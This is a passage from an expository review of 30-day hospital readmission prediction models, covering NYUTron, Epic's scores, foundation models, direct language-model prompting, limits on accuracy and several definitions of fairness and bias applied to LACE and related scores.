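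On the later patients, NYUTron beat a boosted-tree model that used the four LACE variables by 5.4 percentage points, which puts the simpler model at about 0.745. This comparison is fairer than the Maryland one because both models learned from the same hospital system's patients. But a model with only four variables is easy to beat. Jiang and colleagues did not test NYUTron against a model with hundreds of variables from the record, so the study does not show whether the text contains much that the structured record lacks.

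Other results from the study help to explain where the gain came from:

- A boosted-tree model that used word frequencies from the same notes reached only about 0.67, well below the four LACE variables. Having the text was not enough without a model pretrained on language.
- With 1,000 training notes or fewer, NYUTron did about as well as the LACE model. It pulled ahead only with more data, and going from 10,000 notes to 392,336 added just 2.2 points.
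- A language model pretrained on other hospitals' notes, mainly from the University of Florida, reached 0.801 after fine-tuning at NYU. A hospital with enough labelled notes can therefore skip the expensive pretraining.

Jiang and colleagues also compared NYUTron with six physicians on 20 discharge summaries. NYUTron identified 9 of the 11 patients who had been readmitted, while the median physician identified half. Each wrongly flagged one of the nine others. This is weak evidence that the model beats doctors. Five of the six physicians were neurosurgeons or neurosurgery residents, the cases came from the easier random sample, and more than half of the patients had been readmitted, compared with about one in nine in practice. The physicians had also never met the patients.

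### NYUTron on live discharges

From January to April 2022, the researchers ran NYUTron on notes as doctors signed them, without using the predictions to change anyone's care. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 (11.2%) led to a readmission. NYUTron had an AUC of 0.787. It flagged 2,692 of the readmissions, giving a recall of 82.3% and an FNR of 17.7%. Its precision (PPV) was 20.6%.

If 2,692 correct flags were 20.6% of all flags, NYUTron flagged about 13,080 discharges, which is 45% of the total and around 109 a day across the hospital system. The false positive rate was about 40%, compared with 11% in the test against physicians. The researchers had set the threshold for flagging at a predicted risk of only 7% to catch at least 80% of readmissions.

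Many of the readmissions that NYUTron correctly predicted were planned. The label counted any return within 30 days, including planned ones. Physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that the model had flagged and judged that 61 were unplanned, 50 would have counted toward a Medicare penalty and 27 were preventable. The mean predicted risk was 82.1% for the planned returns and 31.9% for the unplanned ones. The discharge note for a planned return may mention the next round of chemotherapy.

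The size of that gap is unreliable because of how the researchers chose the cases. In their results, they describe the 100 readmissions as randomly sampled, but in their methods they report taking 20 from each of the five largest departments, the 10 with the highest predicted risk and the 10 with the lowest. The two averages therefore compare extremes. The sample shows that planned returns were common among the most confident predictions, but it can't show what share of all flagged readmissions were planned or preventable. If the preventable share of all flagged readmissions were also 27%, about one in 18 flagged patients would have had a preventable readmission.

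Jiang and colleagues called for randomized trials to test whether acting on such predictions helps patients. They also found that accuracy varied between departments and patient groups and from month to month.

### Commercial scores and foundation models

Many hospitals get a readmission score with their record system. Epic, a large vendor of such systems, developed one in 2015 from more than 275,000 admissions at 26 American hospitals. It is a logistic regression with 27 variables, chosen by LASSO, a machine-learning method that drops variables that add little. Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model*, tested it at a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland. Its AUC was 0.692, compared with 0.703 for LACE+, an extended version of LACE with 11 variables. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two performed about equally well.

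Having more variables may have been a disadvantage for Epic's model in Lucerne, where it needed more adapting than LACE+. The researchers had to match Epic's diagnosis codes, drug groups and laboratory tests to Swiss ones, and they left out one variable because the hospital had no data for it.

A commercial score can also fail in a narrower group of patients. *Electronic health record-based readmission risk model performance* covers 467 admissions of patients who went home on intravenous antibiotics. Their mean Epic score at discharge was 17.2 if they had an unplanned readmission and 16.8 if they did not. A difference that small implies an AUC barely above 0.5.

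Epic has since built a much larger model called Comet. It is a foundation model, which developers train on a very large body of general data and can then apply to many tasks. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) describe turning the records of 118 million patients into sequences of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results. They trained Comet on most of these sequences to predict the next event, much as chatbots are trained to predict the next word. To estimate a patient's readmission risk, Comet generates many possible futures for that patient. The predicted risk is the share of those futures that include a new hospital stay within 30 days.

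On 10,000 discharges, Comet's AUC was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best model the researchers trained specifically for readmission. Most of the researchers work for Epic, so this is the vendor's own test. They counted any new hospital stay as a readmission unless it began within a day of discharge, and they did not check accuracy or calibration in patient subgroups.

An independent comparison found a smaller gain. In *FoMoH*, Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) trained and tested six kinds of foundation model on records from Columbia University's medical center in New York. They then fitted a logistic regression to each model's summary of the patient, and compared the results with those of conventional models, including boosted trees, trained on simpler features such as age and counts of past events.

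| Model | AUC for 30-day readmission |
|---|---|
| MOTOR | 0.777 |
| CEHR-GPT | 0.773 |
| Best conventional model | 0.765 |
| Mamba | 0.752 |
| Llama | 0.746 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 0.727 |
| CEHR-BERT | 0.724 |

Only two of the six foundation models beat the best conventional one, and by about 0.01. The Llama in the table shares the well-known chatbot's design but was trained only on coded records. Pang and colleagues suggest that the leading models did well because their training covered the time between events as well as their order. They did not fine-tune the foundation models, though doing so might have raised the scores. A version of Mamba trained at Stanford scored 0.717 at Columbia, where the locally trained version scored 0.752. The study also left out patients with less than two years of records, so its results do not cover people who are new to the hospital.

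Learned models may have no advantage in a smaller dataset. *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* (Sharma, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) compared LACE with several models on 5,371 general medical patients at an Australian hospital. LACE had an AUC of 0.61. Logistic regression on 32 variables got 0.62, LASSO 0.63, a neural network and a random forest (another method that combines many trees) 0.60 each, and XGBoost 0.55. XGBoost probably fitted quirks of the training patients that did not recur in others. The researchers excluded 317 patients who came back more than once. Frequent returners are often the easiest to predict, so this may have lowered every model's AUC.

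### Asking a language model for the risk

A general-purpose language model can estimate readmission risk without training on local outcomes. The user describes the patient in text and asks whether they will be readmitted within 30 days. An example prompt in *REACT-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for such predictions, lists the patient's age, sex and diagnoses and ends by telling the model that it is "forced to make this prediction". The prompt's drugs, laboratory results and vital signs come from the first 24 hours in intensive care, so they provide little information about the patient's condition at discharge.

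The most useful recent comparison is by Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*. They tested every model on the same patients from MIMIC-IV, a public research database of records from a Boston hospital. They took each language model's probability from the weight it gave to the possible answers.

| Model | How it learned the task | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Up to 1,000 labelled discharges | 0.684 |
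| MedJev (9 billion parameters) | No readmission labels, but adapted on the hospital's notes | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | Up to 1,000 labelled discharges | 0.654 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Asked directly | 0.650 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Asked directly | 0.555 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Asked directly | 0.501 |

The 9-billion-parameter models came close to XGBoost, and the difference between MedJev and XGBoost is well within the margin of error. But Lee and colleagues limited XGBoost to 1,000 training examples when more than 338,000 were available. A hospital with years of records would have no reason to set that limit. The result matters more for a small or new hospital, which might get a usable ranking from a language model before it has enough data to train its own model.

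MedJev ranked patients much better than it estimated their probability of readmission. Its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 27 percentage points on average, in a group where about 20% of patients returned. Adjusting the predictions with a small set of local outcomes cut the error to about 2 points without changing the order of the patients. A hospital should therefore not quote a language model's unadjusted percentage to a patient, even if the model ranks patients reasonably well.

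These results may not carry over to the much larger models in use in late 2026. Lee and colleagues quote scores for GPT-4 and o1 on medical questions, but they did not test those models on readmission. *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction* (2025) also tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that prompting it directly gave no better results than training a model on labelled cases. The readmission rate predicted by direct prompting was also far from the actual rate.

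Two other results are less impressive than they look. *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 put about 71% to 73% of 300 patients in the correct risk category, while three older models managed 33% to 41%. But the correct category depended on a patient's total number of readmissions in the database, not on whether they returned within 30 days. The middle category also covered roughly half of the distribution, so always answering "medium" might have beaten the older models. In *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025), two conventional baseline models have AUCs of 0.46 and 0.56. The 0.46 is for a logistic regression, and a result worse than guessing suggests a problem with the setup, so outperforming that baseline is weak evidence of a better model.

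### The gain on the same patients

AUCs from different studies can't show which model is better, because some groups of patients are harder to rank than others. The Baltimore score ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 across its three hospitals. In a summary of earlier work, *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) lists about 0.68 for LACE and 0.75 to 0.76 for a deep-learning model from 2018, a difference of at least 0.07. Within the 2018 study, the model's gain over a points score was smaller, about 0.05, because HOSPITAL reached 0.70 there, as Morgan and colleagues note.

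The table therefore includes only comparisons within a study.

| Study | Simpler model | AUC | Newer or more complex model | AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan and colleagues | Modified LACE, published weights | 0.66 | Baltimore score | 0.78 | +0.12 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Boosted trees on LACE variables | 0.745 | NYUTron | 0.799 | +0.05 |
| Waxler and colleagues | Best task-specific model | 0.717 | Comet | 0.770 | +0.05 |
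| Sharma and colleagues | LACE | 0.61 | LASSO, the best of four | 0.63 | +0.02 |
| Pang and colleagues | Best conventional model | 0.765 | MOTOR, the best of six | 0.777 | +0.01 |
| Hwang and colleagues | LACE+ | 0.703 | Epic's 27-variable score | 0.692 | −0.01 |
| Lee and colleagues | XGBoost, up to 1,000 examples | 0.684 | Qwen3.5-9B, asked directly | 0.650 | −0.03 |

The differences tend to shrink as the simpler model gets stronger. A hospital that uses LACE with its published weights and has a few hundred thousand past discharges could probably gain a lot by training boosted trees on its own records. Moving from boosted trees to a foundation model might add 0.01 to 0.05. The Australian result suggests that a few thousand patients may be too few for either step to help.

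### Why accuracy stays modest

When comparing a patient who was readmitted with one who wasn't, even the best of these models gives the wrong patient the higher risk about a fifth of the time. The same methods predict death in hospital far better from the same hospitals' records. MOTOR had an AUC of 0.958 for death and 0.777 for readmission, and NYUTron had 0.949 and 0.799. Weak methods and poor records therefore can't be the whole reason for the errors, and something about readmission itself makes it harder to predict.

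Missed readmissions add noise to the label, but they lower the AUC only slightly. Hospitals miss readmissions that happen elsewhere, and Sharma and colleagues cite estimates that 15% to 20% of patients who return go to a different hospital. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients return, that 30 of them go elsewhere, and that the hospital counts those 30 as not readmitted. If they resemble the other 120, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 would have a measured AUC of 0.79. The Maryland and Australian studies also counted returns to other hospitals in the region, and their AUCs were still modest.

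Counting planned returns probably makes models look better, as it seems to have done for the simplified HOSPITAL score. The NYUTron, Comet and Columbia studies all used labels that include planned returns, so their AUCs for unplanned readmission may well be lower than the published ones. Admission decisions also add noise to the labels that is harder to deal with, since two equally ill patients may go to the same emergency department on different nights and only one may be admitted. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

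Events after discharge are a more convincing explanation. A patient may fall, catch an infection or react badly to a new drug, and records from the day of discharge can't include these later events. Among the patients on intravenous antibiotics, unplanned readmissions occurred an average of 12 days after discharge, and 17 of the 94 were for adverse effects of the antibiotics.

Chance limits the AUC of even a perfect model. If 600 of 1,000 patients have a true risk of 5%, 300 have a risk of 20% and 100 have a risk of 60%, an average of 150 will be readmitted. A model that gave every patient the correct risk would be perfectly calibrated, and no information from before discharge could improve it. Its AUC would be only 0.78, because 30 of the readmissions would come from the low-risk group and 40 of the high-risk patients would not be readmitted.

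These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true spread of risk. If the real limit on AUC were close to 0.8, more data and larger models should bring little improvement. NYUTron's small gain from nearly 40 times as many notes is consistent with such a limit, as is the narrow lead of the best foundation models at Columbia. But Comet's AUC for readmission kept rising with model size, so some further improvement may be possible.

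Missing social information is a third possible explanation. Records seldom show reliably whether a patient has someone at home to help, can afford the drugs or has a way to get to a follow-up visit. In Maryland, all of the scores did worst at the safety-net hospital, where the Baltimore score's AUC was 0.66. That hospital supplied only a tenth of the test patients, so the Baltimore model may also have been trained on fewer patients from there. But a shortage of training patients can't explain why LACE and HOSPITAL did worse there too, since neither was developed with data from any of the three hospitals.

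Adding the social data that hospitals already have does not seem to solve the problem. The Baltimore score could use home zip code, insurance type and homelessness, although Morgan and colleagues doubt how accurate such entries are. The Australian models included frailty, living situation and a measure of disadvantage in the patient's area, and none had an AUC above 0.63. These variables are crude, however. For example, an area score gives the same value to everyone in a poor neighborhood, whether or not they have family to help them. A proper test would be to ask patients about their circumstances before discharge and check whether the answers improve predictions for those patients.

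## What it means for a readmission score to be biased

In Maryland, LACE, HOSPITAL and the Baltimore score all ranked patients least accurately at the hospital that mostly treats poor people. Many people would call that bias. Researchers use the word for at least four different problems, though, and a score can have one without the others:

- The error rates differ. For example, the score labels 30% of the readmitted patients in one group low-risk, but 50% of those in another.
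- The calibration differs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 20 in 100 return in one group and 28 in 100 in another.
- The AUC differs, so the score ranks patients better within one group than within another.
- The label reflects need less well in one group, for instance because its members often stay at home when they are ill enough for a hospital bed.

How much an error matters depends on what the high-risk label leads to. Much of the research on biased scores concerns American criminal courts, where a high-risk label can mean a harsher sentence, so false positives do the most obvious harm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that a high-risk label can also be a benefit, when it brings help. A high-risk readmission score usually brings extra help, so a false positive mostly takes up a nurse's time, while a false negative means that a patient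 who will be readmitted goes home without it.

This suggests comparing false negative rates first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for screening tests that trigger a second look, but puts calibration first for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. Hospitals often use the same readmission score in both ways.

### Measuring calibration in each group

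To compare calibration between groups, researchers can fit a regression of the actual outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds, separately for each group. The intercept indicates whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, and the slope whether they are too spread out or too close together. A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* applies this method in a large health system. The intercept was −1.17 for White patients and −1.07 for Black patients, so the model overstated the risk of malnutrition in both groups, slightly more for White patients. After the researchers adjusted the predictions, the intercepts were −0.15 and 0, respectively.

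A score can be well calibrated for a group without being useful to it. Suppose 20% of a group's patients are readmitted, and a model gives every patient in the group a predicted risk of 20%. The model is perfectly calibrated for that group, but if the hospital helps only patients with a predicted risk above 25%, nobody in the group gets help. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, point out that a poorly fitted model with severe fairness problems can also pass a test of equal calibration.

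### Why equal PPVs and equal error rates conflict

The best-known dispute over these definitions was about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found a much higher FPR for Black defendants than for white ones. COMPAS's developer replied that its PPV was about the same for both. Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct, and that the gap in FPR followed from the similar PPVs because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones.

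The proof only requires counting patients. Take a group of N patients with a base rate of p. The number who return is N × p, and the score correctly labels a share (1 − FNR) of them high-risk, which gives N × p × (1 − FNR) true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. At a PPV of 25%, for example, that is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The FPR is the number of false positives divided by the N × (1 − p) patients who do not return. N cancels, which leaves:

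FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any score and any threshold. Suppose a score has a PPV of 25% and an FNR of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, but the base rate is 20% in one group and 8.5% in the other.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | 200 | 85 |
| Readmitted and labelled high-risk | 120 | 51 |
| All patients labelled high-risk | 480 | 204 |
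| Labelled high-risk but not readmitted | 360 | 153 |
| All patients not readmitted | 800 | 915 |
| FPR | 45% | 17% |

No change to the score can equalize the FPRs while keeping the FNR and PPV equal across the two groups. If the group with the higher base rate had an FPR of 17% and the same FNR, it would have about 134 false positives. Its PPV would rise to 47%, so its patients labeled high-risk would be more likely to return than those in the other group, where the PPV is 25%.

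Hospitals usually set one threshold for everyone and let all three rates vary between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with a well-calibrated score and two groups whose base rates work out at about 50% and 30%. At a common threshold, the PPVs are close, at 73% and 69%, but the FPRs are 27% and 9%, and the FNRs are 28% and 53%. Lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate brings both of its error rates to about 27%, but its PPV falls to about 54% by the formula above.

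Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for predicted probabilities, without any threshold. For readmission, the result concerns three conditions: predictions are calibrated in each group, readmitted patients have the same average predicted risk in both groups, and patients who are not readmitted also have the same average predicted risk in both groups.

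In a group with base rate p, let x be the average predicted risk for patients who return and y the average for those who don't. Calibration makes the group's overall average predicted risk equal to p, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p. Rearranging gives p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Readmission models are far from perfect, so when base rates clearly differ, at least one condition must fail noticeably.

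### What a gap in error rates can and cannot show

A gap in error rates between groups is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the score. Pfohl and colleagues found that even the best possible model, which gives every patient the correct risk given the available data, generally performs differently across groups when the groups' patients differ. They recommend also comparing groups after reweighting patients so that the groups match on, for example, illnesses or predicted risk. Even the reweighted comparison can't always show whether a gap comes from a badly fitted model or a real difference between the groups.

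An FPR can also change when nothing changes for the patients labelled high-risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that adding low-risk people to a group lowers its FPR, because the denominator grows. In the table above, suppose the hospital also admits 400 people from the first group with mild illnesses, and none of them is labelled high-risk or readmitted. The FPR falls from 45% to 30%, but the same 360 patients get unnecessary calls.

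A readmission model can therefore pass one fairness test and fail another. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study of four readmission models covering 112,077 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer. The models' AUCs, false positive rates and false negative rates all differed significantly by race. Yet all four models passed the "four-fifths rule" for Black patients compared with White patients. This rule comes from American employment law and requires the ratio of two groups' rates of favorable predictions to be between about 0.80 and 1.25.

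The result of the four-fifths rule can depend on which label counts as favorable. If a score labels 15% of one group and 10% of another high-risk, the ratio is 1.5 and the score fails. The shares labeled low-risk are 85% and 90%, a ratio of 0.94, so the same score passes when those shares are compared.

Leaving out one of the rates can also hide a difference between groups. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) tested a learned model on 62,285 admissions to a Boston hospital. The FNR was 38.6% for White patients and 38.7% for Black patients, and the PPVs were 28.5% and 28.6%. Adisa concludes that the model is equitable, but doesn't report the FPR or the base rate by race. If the base rates were 17% for White patients and 22% for Black patients, for instance, the FPRs would be about 32% and 43%.

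Base rates also change over time, so a gap measured once may not last. *Emerging algorithmic bias* covers 1.7 million surgical cases at hospitals for American veterans. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of cases in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. They were more common among Black patients than White patients, particularly from 2016 to 2020.

### AUC within a group and between groups

A score will usually have a lower AUC in a group whose patients resemble one another, even if each point means the same there as anywhere else. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a formula for this:

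AUC = Φ(σ × β / √2)

Here β is the increase in the log-odds of readmission for each point on the score, and σ is the standard deviation of the score, which measures how much scores vary among patients. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed, with the same spread among patients who are readmitted and patients who aren't. When β is 1, the AUC is 0.76 if σ is 1 and 0.64 if σ is 0.5.

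The effect also appears in real data. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a test of a heart disease model in several groups of patients. The model's AUC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of the patients' ages.

On a ward where nearly everyone has several chronic diseases and a long stay, LACE scores bunch together near the top, so LACE would probably have a lower AUC there than in the whole hospital. This puts those patients at a disadvantage because the hospital can't tell as easily which of them need help most. Fixing this would require new information that separates one very ill patient from another, rather than an adjustment to the group's points.

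Equal AUCs within groups can also miss a bias, because each AUC compares patients only with others in the same group. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) gives this as a reason not to judge fairness by comparing groups' AUCs. Suppose a score has an AUC of 0.70 within each of two groups, A and B. Adding half a standard deviation to the score of everyone in A leaves both AUCs at 0.70. But if the scores follow bell curves, a readmitted patient from A now has about an 81% chance of outranking a patient from B who wasn't readmitted, while a readmitted patient from B has only a 57% chance of outranking a patient from A who wasn't. If a nurse can phone only the 100 patients with the highest scores, too few of them will come from B.

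*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) explains how the overall AUC combines within-group and between-group comparisons, weighted by how common each kind of pair is. A hospital can detect a shift like this one by calculating the between-group figures separately.

### Readmission as a measure of need

All of these rates are calculated with recorded readmissions as the ground truth. But a readmission records hospital use, which depends on how ill a patient becomes and on whether they can reach a hospital, afford the bill and bring themselves to go.

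In the invented example below, 200 of 1,000 patients in each group become ill enough to need a hospital bed within 30 days. Of those 200, 90% go to hospital in group A but only 60% in group B. In both groups, the score labels 60% of the patients who need a bed as high-risk, along with 15% of those who don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need a hospital bed | 200 | 200 |
| Readmitted | 180 | 120 |
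| Labelled high-risk | 240 | 240 |
| Labelled high-risk and readmitted | 108 | 72 |
| Measured PPV | 45% | 30% |
| Measured FPR | 16% | 19% |
| Measured FNR | 40% | 40% |

The score seems to exaggerate the risk in group B because 48 of the group's false positives are patients who needed a hospital and didn't go. If the hospital retrains the score on these records to correct this apparent error, patients in group B will get lower scores and less help than equally ill patients in group A.

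Wang, Landers and colleagues describe a similar problem with another label, future health care costs. Hospitals used commercial tools that predicted these costs to choose patients for extra care. Costs tend to be lower for Black patients because they are less likely to seek or receive care. As a result, White patients got the same risk scores as sicker Black patients, and the number of Black patients selected for extra care fell by more than half. Readmission is probably closer to patients' need for care than cost is, but both measure the care patients use.

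It isn't clear which groups the readmission label disadvantages, or by how much. Wang, Landers and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients and poorer patients more often visit emergency departments for routine care, which would raise their LACE scores even if they don't need more care. Wang, Weiner and colleagues suggest that White and wealthier patients overuse hospitals while disadvantaged patients put off going to them. Both could be true, for different kinds of visits, but neither study measured need directly.

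Poor access to care affects a model's input variables as well as its label. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the health records of 134,513 Americans with the illnesses they reported in a survey. More than half had delayed care or had trouble affording it. For 29 of 37 conditions, the records of people with these problems were significantly more likely to be missing a diagnosis the person had reported. Among people who reported high blood pressure, for example, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with access problems and 41% of those without.

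Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes within two years. It identified 66% of the new cases among people with no access problems, 58% among those who had trouble affording care and 57% among those who had delayed it. When the researchers added self-reported illnesses, the figure for people who had trouble affording care rose from 58% to 69%.

This was a diabetes model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to readmission. The mechanism probably does, because LACE gives 2 points for heart failure and 2 for COPD only if someone has recorded the diagnosis. The diabetes study's labels may also be wrong, since people who avoid doctors may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the model's true sensitivity in those groups could differ from the measured one.

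### Patients who die after discharge

Death distorts the label more predictably, because a patient who dies at home counts as a success in a plain tally of readmissions. Statisticians call death a competing outcome because it prevents readmission.

Among frail patients, deaths without readmission can be common enough to substantially affect a score's false positive rate (FPR). *Safe homecoming intervention after hospital discharge*, a study of Swedish patients aged 75 or over, reports that within 30 days of discharge, 99 of the 512 people in its comparison group (19.3%) had returned to hospital and 43 (8.4%) had died. Some of the 43 may have returned before they died. But if none had, and a score had labelled all of them high-risk, they would account for about 10 percentage points of its FPR.

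A score that reflects severe illness is likely to be high for patients who soon die. *Utility of the LACE index to assess risk of mortality and readmission* covers 164 patients with spinal infections, of whom 10 died within 30 days. The average LACE score was 13.4 for those who died and 11.0 for the rest. The study is small, but the result is unsurprising because van Walraven and colleagues designed LACE to predict death as well as readmission. A hospital that checks LACE only against readmissions counts a correct prediction of death as a false positive, most often in the groups with the most deaths.

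Researchers handle the problem in several ways:

- They count death and readmission together, as LACE does. This is simple, but it treats a death and a two-day stay as equally bad.
- They treat death as a separate outcome. *Machine learning-based prediction model for 30-day readmission risk in elderly patients* follows patients only until death and reports the death rate separately.
- They count days out of hospital. *Cross-sectoral follow-up after hospital discharge from a geriatric ward*, a trial protocol, includes this measure partly because death affects it less than it affects a yes-or-no readmission outcome.

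### A checklist for readmission models

In 2022, Wang, Landers and colleagues published an 11-question checklist for finding six possible sources of bias before a hospital starts to use a model.

| Source of bias | How it can arise |
|---|---|
| Label | The model predicts a poor stand-in for the outcome that matters, such as cost instead of need |
| Modeling | The choice of variables or method puts some groups at a disadvantage |
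| Population | The patients in the training data differ from those the hospital treats |
| Measurement | Data are less complete or less accurate for some groups |
| Missing validation | Nobody has tested whether performance differs between groups |
| Human use | Staff respond differently to the same score depending on the patient |

People may also act on a score differently for different groups, a bias that errors in the score can't explain. Wang, Landers and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants, with or without an estimate of the risk of reoffending. When judges saw the estimate, the chance of a prison sentence fell from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but rose from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. Something similar could happen on a ward if, for example, nurses put more effort into following up some high-risk patients than others.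 The researchers found no studies of how LACE, HOSPITAL, ACG or HATRIX affects clinical decisions. For another readmission model, actual enrollment in a prevention program matched the score for only 65% of patients.

Wang, Landers and colleagues applied the checklist to these four models, imagining a hospital concerned about unfair treatment of Black patients and patients with low socioeconomic status. They concluded that LACE and HOSPITAL had the greatest potential to introduce bias, ACG had the most areas of uncertainty, and HATRIX raised the fewest concerns.

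All four models predict hospital use instead of need. They rely on diagnoses and past care, which hospitals record more thoroughly for some patients than others. None of the validation studies that the researchers found compared performance by race or socioeconomic status.

LACE uses only four variables and HOSPITAL only seven, so they may also leave out important differences between patients. In one study that Wang, Landers and colleagues cite, racial differences in readmission after a heart attack disappeared once the analysis included a comprehensive set of patient characteristics.

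One researcher judged each model from published documents, and at least two others checked the verdict. Nobody ran the models on patients, so the findings depend on how much each model's developers had published. Wang, Landers and colleagues warn that their ratings don't mean that any of the four models is inherently better or worse than the others.

### Race and income in Maryland and Florida

Two years later, Wang, Weiner and colleagues ran LACE, a modified HOSPITAL score and the Medicare hospital-wide model on 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida, and measured how the models' errors differed by race and income. They did not test for bias by age, sex or procedure type. They classed patients as low-income if they lived in the poorest quarter of zip codes, so this group reflects the neighborhood's income rather than the patient's own.

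They tested the Medicare model only on general medical patients, both with its published weights and after retraining it on half of each state's data. The table shows their results for LACE and the retrained Medicare model.

| Model and state | FNR: White / Black | FPR: White / Black | FNR: other / low income | FPR: other / low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72% / 63% | 11% / 16% | 71% / 65% | 11% / 15% |
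| LACE, Florida | 71% / 60% | 12% / 18% | 70% / 64% | 12% / 16% |
| Retrained Medicare model, Maryland | 31% / 26% | 31% / 35% | 30% / 27% | 31% / 35% |
| Retrained Medicare model, Florida | 41% / 28% | 30% / 38% | 40% / 35% | 31% / 34% |

In every row, White patients and patients from outside the poorest areas had the higher FNR, meaning that the scores more often labelled them low-risk before a readmission. Black patients and low-income patients had the higher FPR. A footnote gives a P value of .41 for the racial gap in LACE's FNR in Maryland, which would mean that the gap could easily be due to chance. That P value is almost certainly a mistake, because the gap is 9 or 10 points and was calculated from nearly 195,000 readmissions.

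The retrained Medicare model has much lower FNRs than LACE at least partly because it labelled far more patients high-risk, as its FPR of about 32% shows. Wang, Weiner and colleagues chose its threshold to maximize sensitivity plus specificity. For LACE they used the usual threshold of 10, which labelled about 14% of Maryland patients high-risk. The lower FNRs therefore don't show that the Medicare model is much better. The AUC is a fairer comparison, though the patients still differ. It was 0.74 for the retrained model in Maryland and 0.68 for LACE.

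Retraining narrowed the racial gaps and improved the ranking. In Maryland, the Medicare model's FNR with its published weights was 10 points higher for White patients, and its FPR was 11 points higher for Black patients. After retraining, the FNR gap was 5 points and the FPR gap was 4. In Florida, the FNR gap fell from 18 points to 13 and the FPR gap from 13 to 8. The thresholds changed along with the weights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the weights alone. Under Adisa's rule, which allows an FNR gap of up to 10 points, the retrained model would pass in Maryland and fail in Florida.

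The modified HOSPITAL score had some of the smallest gaps, with false positive rates in Maryland of 10% for White patients and 12% for Black patients. But its false negative rates there were 75% and 69%, so it missed most readmissions in both groups.

### Why the gaps need careful reading

Wang, Weiner and colleagues warn against taking the error rates at face value, as a sign that hospitals are missing chances to help White and wealthier patients while wasting effort on Black and poorer ones. Black and low-income patients had more chronic diseases, longer stays and more readmissions, so a hospital that gave them less help because of their higher FPR would be taking it from the sicker group.

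The researchers offer several explanations for the pattern but tested none of them. White and wealthier patients may go to hospital when their risk isn't high. Black and poorer patients may need a hospital but not go, as in the example of groups A and B. Black patients were also more likely to be treated at major teaching hospitals, which may prevent more readmissions among patients who really were at high risk.

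A simpler explanation may account for much of the gap. In Maryland, LACE labelled 18.6% of discharges of Black patients high-risk, compared with 12.9% for White patients. Combining the published error rates with the base rates of 12.8% and 11.1% gives the chance of readmission for each label:

| LACE in Maryland | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted, of those labelled high-risk | 24% | 25% |
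| Readmitted, of those labelled low-risk | 9% | 10% |

Each label therefore meant nearly the same risk of readmission for both groups. More Black patients had long stays and several chronic diseases, so more of them reached 10 points. This alone lowers their false negative rate and raises their false positive rate, and would do so even with the best possible model. In Florida, about 28% of the White patients and 32% of the Black patients whom LACE labelled high-risk were readmitted, so if anything LACE understated the risk for Black patients there.

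LACE could still be biased, because these figures rely on recorded readmissions. If Black patients more often stayed at home when they needed a hospital, their true risk was higher than the records show. The score would then underestimate their need even with equal PPVs.

### Mistakes in the calibration results

Wang, Weiner and colleagues also report that calibration was better for White patients than for Black patients. They base this on Brier scores, but in every group and for every model, the Brier score equals the share of wrong labels. With LACE in Maryland, for example, both are 0.18 for White patients and 0.22 for Black patients.

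A Brier score calculated from predicted yes-or-no labels instead of probabilities equals the error rate, because it averages squared errors that are 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one.

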